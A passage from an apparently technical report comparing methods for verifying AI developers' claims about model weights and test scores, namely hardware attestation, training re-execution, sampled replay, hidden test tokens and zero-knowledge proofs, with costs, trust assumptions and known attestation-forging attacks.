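Suppose a developer claims that the weights behind a published commitment scored 12% on a test of 1,000 hazardous-knowledge questions. Running such a test on Llama 4 Maverick costs about seven cents, and proving the score at FlashProve's speed costs about $5. No frontier developer would accept weaker evidence to save $5, so for this claim a rival method needs an advantage other than price. Price matters much more for a $100 million training run, where a full proof would cost billions of dollars.

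### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its memory. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

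Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such statements. For the example claim it would work like this:

1. The enclave starts from public software, creates an encryption key and attests to both.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its weights for the enclave and sends them in. The auditor does the same with its questions and scoring program.
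3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the total, 12%.
4. The chip signs a statement that links this total to hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program. The statement goes into a public log.

With an enclave, the auditor never receives the weights and the developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them on the next model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would see the questions. The enclave can also run the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the score doesn't have to come from a rounded copy.

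Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran without a GPU, so it used a rounded, 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the full-precision model on an ordinary GPU. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the full-precision model scored 58.9%.

GPUs with enclaves remove most of this overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models of up to 397 billion weights with the protection on and off. Inference lost 1 to 3% of its speed when well configured, and 30 to 40% with poor settings. The arithmetic was no slower, but encrypting messages added delay. For example, sending an instruction from the main processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Training lost 10 to 13% of its speed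 because the eight GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

Attestation's low overhead matters most once a model is in use. Proving every answer from a service that handles a trillion tokens a day would take about 105,000 GPUs, while attesting the answers would slow the service by a few percent. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal despite its name, the server hashes the weights it loads and puts the hash in its own attestation. A user can then compare that hash with the one in the audit certificate. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that collects the outputs in a Merkle tree and has the chip sign only the root, so the chip doesn't have to sign every answer separately.

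If the 10 to 13% held for a whole cluster, attesting the 100-million-dollar run would cost 10 to 13 million dollars, but nobody has shown that it does. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives a limit of eight Blackwell GPUs per protected machine, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA advertises protection for a full rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips. A frontier run would still need many racks, and the auditor would have to check that their separate attestations all describe the same run.

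### Who could forge an attestation

Anyone who holds a valid signing key can sign a statement that any weights got any score, much as someone who knew the secret behind a trusted setup could forge a proof. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to have designed the chip well, and outsiders can check little of this. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only one component of NVIDIA's system is open source, and the researchers had to guess how some of the others work.

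The auditor also has to trust whoever can touch the machine, which is often the developer, who can keep it in its own building for as long as it likes. Manufacturers don't promise protection against such an attacker. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had defeated the memory encryption of recent servers with a device attached to the memory. They extracted signing keys and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work outside the enclave. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps such attacks out of scope too. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks to get very low overhead.

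Researchers have since found other ways to forge attestations. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with a cheap device and brief physical access to the server can forge attestation reports on Intel machines. One of two new attacks on AMD machines also produces forged reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

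Moving the machine to a neutral data center would stop the developer from tampering with it, but someone there might break the enclave and copy the weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers. The auditor then needs only one manufacturer's hardware to be sound, but the developer takes on more risk because a single broken enclave is enough to leak the weights.

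Rival states have a further reason to refuse. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and a Chinese inspector could not rule out that one of them had given a signing key to the US government. An American inspector would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from a data center controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own. Participants discussed tamper-evident enclosures and open-source chip designs as partial remedies. But an insurer that mainly wants to catch a mix-up of model versions can reasonably accept an attestation today.

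### Re-execution

An auditor can avoid trusting the developer's chips by repeating the work elsewhere. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) turned this into a procedure for settling disputes. "Optimistic" means that everyone accepts the training run unless an auditor challenges it. At the time, the only chained proof for a deep network still took 22 minutes per update.

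The developer puts hashes of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree. A challenger repeats the entire run, builds its own tree and compares the roots. If the roots differ, the two sides compare one branch at a time until they find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

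Re-execution works only if an honest rerun gives identical weights, and different types of GPU round differently. Srivastava and colleagues had the developer and auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round each result to 32 bits. When a result fell close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers, the developer recorded which way it had rounded, and the auditor copied that choice. Across three types of GPU, the final weights matched exactly for an image network with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A dishonest developer could choose rounding directions to steer the model, but the auditor copied only about 20 to 25 of them per update, which leaves little room to do so.

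The auditor in this design sees the weights, the data and the settings. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it suits only auditors the developer will share its weights with. Repeating a frontier run would also cost as much as the original.

Current proposals repeat a random sample of the work instead. Cankaya's emulator reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so an auditor could do this without owning the same type of GPU. An auditor who distrusts NVIDIA could use processors from a manufacturer they trust. They would still need the exact weights, the operator's settings and the number of requests that ran together. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the emulator matched the GPU's intermediate values exactly in the blocks Cankaya compared. Cankaya did not emulate larger models, but repeated GPU runs of several, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, gave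 identical results.

The example test on Maverick takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. One large server processor could run it in 36 minutes at the speed Cankaya assumes, or in at least six hours with emulation overhead. Someone would first have to extend the emulator to mixture-of-experts models, which Cankaya expects to be straightforward. Emulating training would take more work, since Cankaya covered only inference.

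Who sees the weights depends on where the rerun takes place:

- A government institute that already has the weights can rerun the test on its own machines. Everyone else has to take its word for the result.
- The auditor can lock its own machine in the developer's building and limit what leaves it. At 1,000 bits per second, copying Maverick's 232 gigabytes of weights would take about 59 years. A five-kilobyte description of a secret training method would take 40 seconds, so the limit protects the weights much better than it protects ideas.
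- If the developer supplies the machine, the weights stay with the developer, but the auditor cannot tell which program or weights the machine used. It needs an attestation or a proof to find out.

### Checks that reuse privacy techniques

A customer who hides a question from the computer answering it can use the same secrecy to catch cheating. In the main version tested in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, two computers run the model together, each with a scrambled share of the question, and neither can read the question alone. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions, arranged so they don't affect the answer, and already knows what scores the right model gives for them. The computers can't tell which tokens are the test, so they can't save work by running a model that needs less computation on the rest.

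The scores identify a model well. Differences between honest GPU runs changed them by a total of at most 11, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. But a dishonest provider that skips one token of a 100-token question would avoid the three test tokens 97% of the time. To prevent this, the customer also adds one of 100 known noise patterns to the question and checks that a recognizer can identify the pattern at every position in the output. The recognizer is right about 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and the customer rejects any mismatch, an honest provider would fail about 72% of checks on a 128-token question. Tolerating a few mismatches would fix this but let a dishonest provider skip a few tokens.

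The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it disappears if the two computers collude. The method also assumes public weights. If the weights were secret, the developer would have to supply the expected scores for the test tokens, and the auditor would need a reason to believe them.

This approach took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. FlashProve has since removed that speed advantage. It processes requests in batches and proves a full 1,024-token window of a much larger model in 9.3 seconds per request, though on a newer GPU. The privacy method still has the advantage of keeping the question hidden.

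### The methods side by side

| Method | What is revealed | Who must be trusted | Overhead | Largest model tested | Can third parties use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | score and usually architecture; developer sees the questions | designers of the proof system and verifier | 72–94 times the GPU time of the test | 400 billion weights | yes, anyone can check it |
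| Attested hardware | score only, if the enclave holds | chip manufacturer and everyone with access to the machine | 1–3% for inference, 10–13% for training | 397 billion weights for speed, 8 billion for a full audit | yes, if they trust the manufacturer |
| Full rerun of training | weights, data and settings, to the auditor | at least one honest auditor | 20–40% for the developer, plus the whole rerun | 117 million weights | only if a judge repeats the disputed steps |
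| Replay of a sample | weights, to the replay machine | owner of the replay machine | almost none for the developer; emulation is at least 10 times slower than a normal run | 4 billion weights for emulation, 30 billion or more for repeated GPU runs | only if they trust the auditor |
| Hidden test tokens | weights are public; the question stays hidden | two computers that do not collude, and whoever prepared the expected scores | 22 seconds per token | 7 billion weights | only if they trust the customer |

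A cryptographic proof is the only one of these methods that works when the developer will not let its weights leave its machines and the auditor trusts none of those machines. Rival states are in this position, as is a member of the public who does not trust the developer, the auditor or the chip manufacturer. For the example claim, $5 is a small price for not needing that trust, unless the questions have to stay secret from the developer.

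### Proofs for a small, disputed part

An auditor can keep most of the questions secret without relying entirely on a chip. The enclave runs all 1,000 questions and publishes the score with a Merkle root of the individual answers. The auditor then picks ten questions at random, reveals them, and asks the developer to prove the model's answers. If the true score was 70%, anyone who forged an attestation of 12% had to falsify at least 580 answers. The chance that none of those answers is among the ten checked is about 1 in 6,000, and the other 990 questions stay secret. The proofs and the enclave should use the same arithmetic, or the auditor has to allow for a few mismatches even when the developer is honest.

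For training, a proof could replace the judge in Srivastava and colleagues' procedure, so no judge would see the weights. If the developer also commits to the intermediate values of each update, the two sides can continue their search inside the disputed update. Finding one update among a million takes 20 comparisons, finding one of its 2,600 matrix multiplications takes 12 more, and finding one of the 33.6 million entries in the result takes another 25. The disputed entry is a sum of 16,384 products. Proving it in floating-point arithmetic takes 90 constraints per product, or about 1.5 million in total. At the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, this takes about a second and a half, plus the time for hashing.

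Someone still has to repeat the run to detect a problem, and the machine they use needs the weights. An auditor's machine in the developer's building could replay only a sample of updates, which would take less computation but be less likely to catch a single false update.
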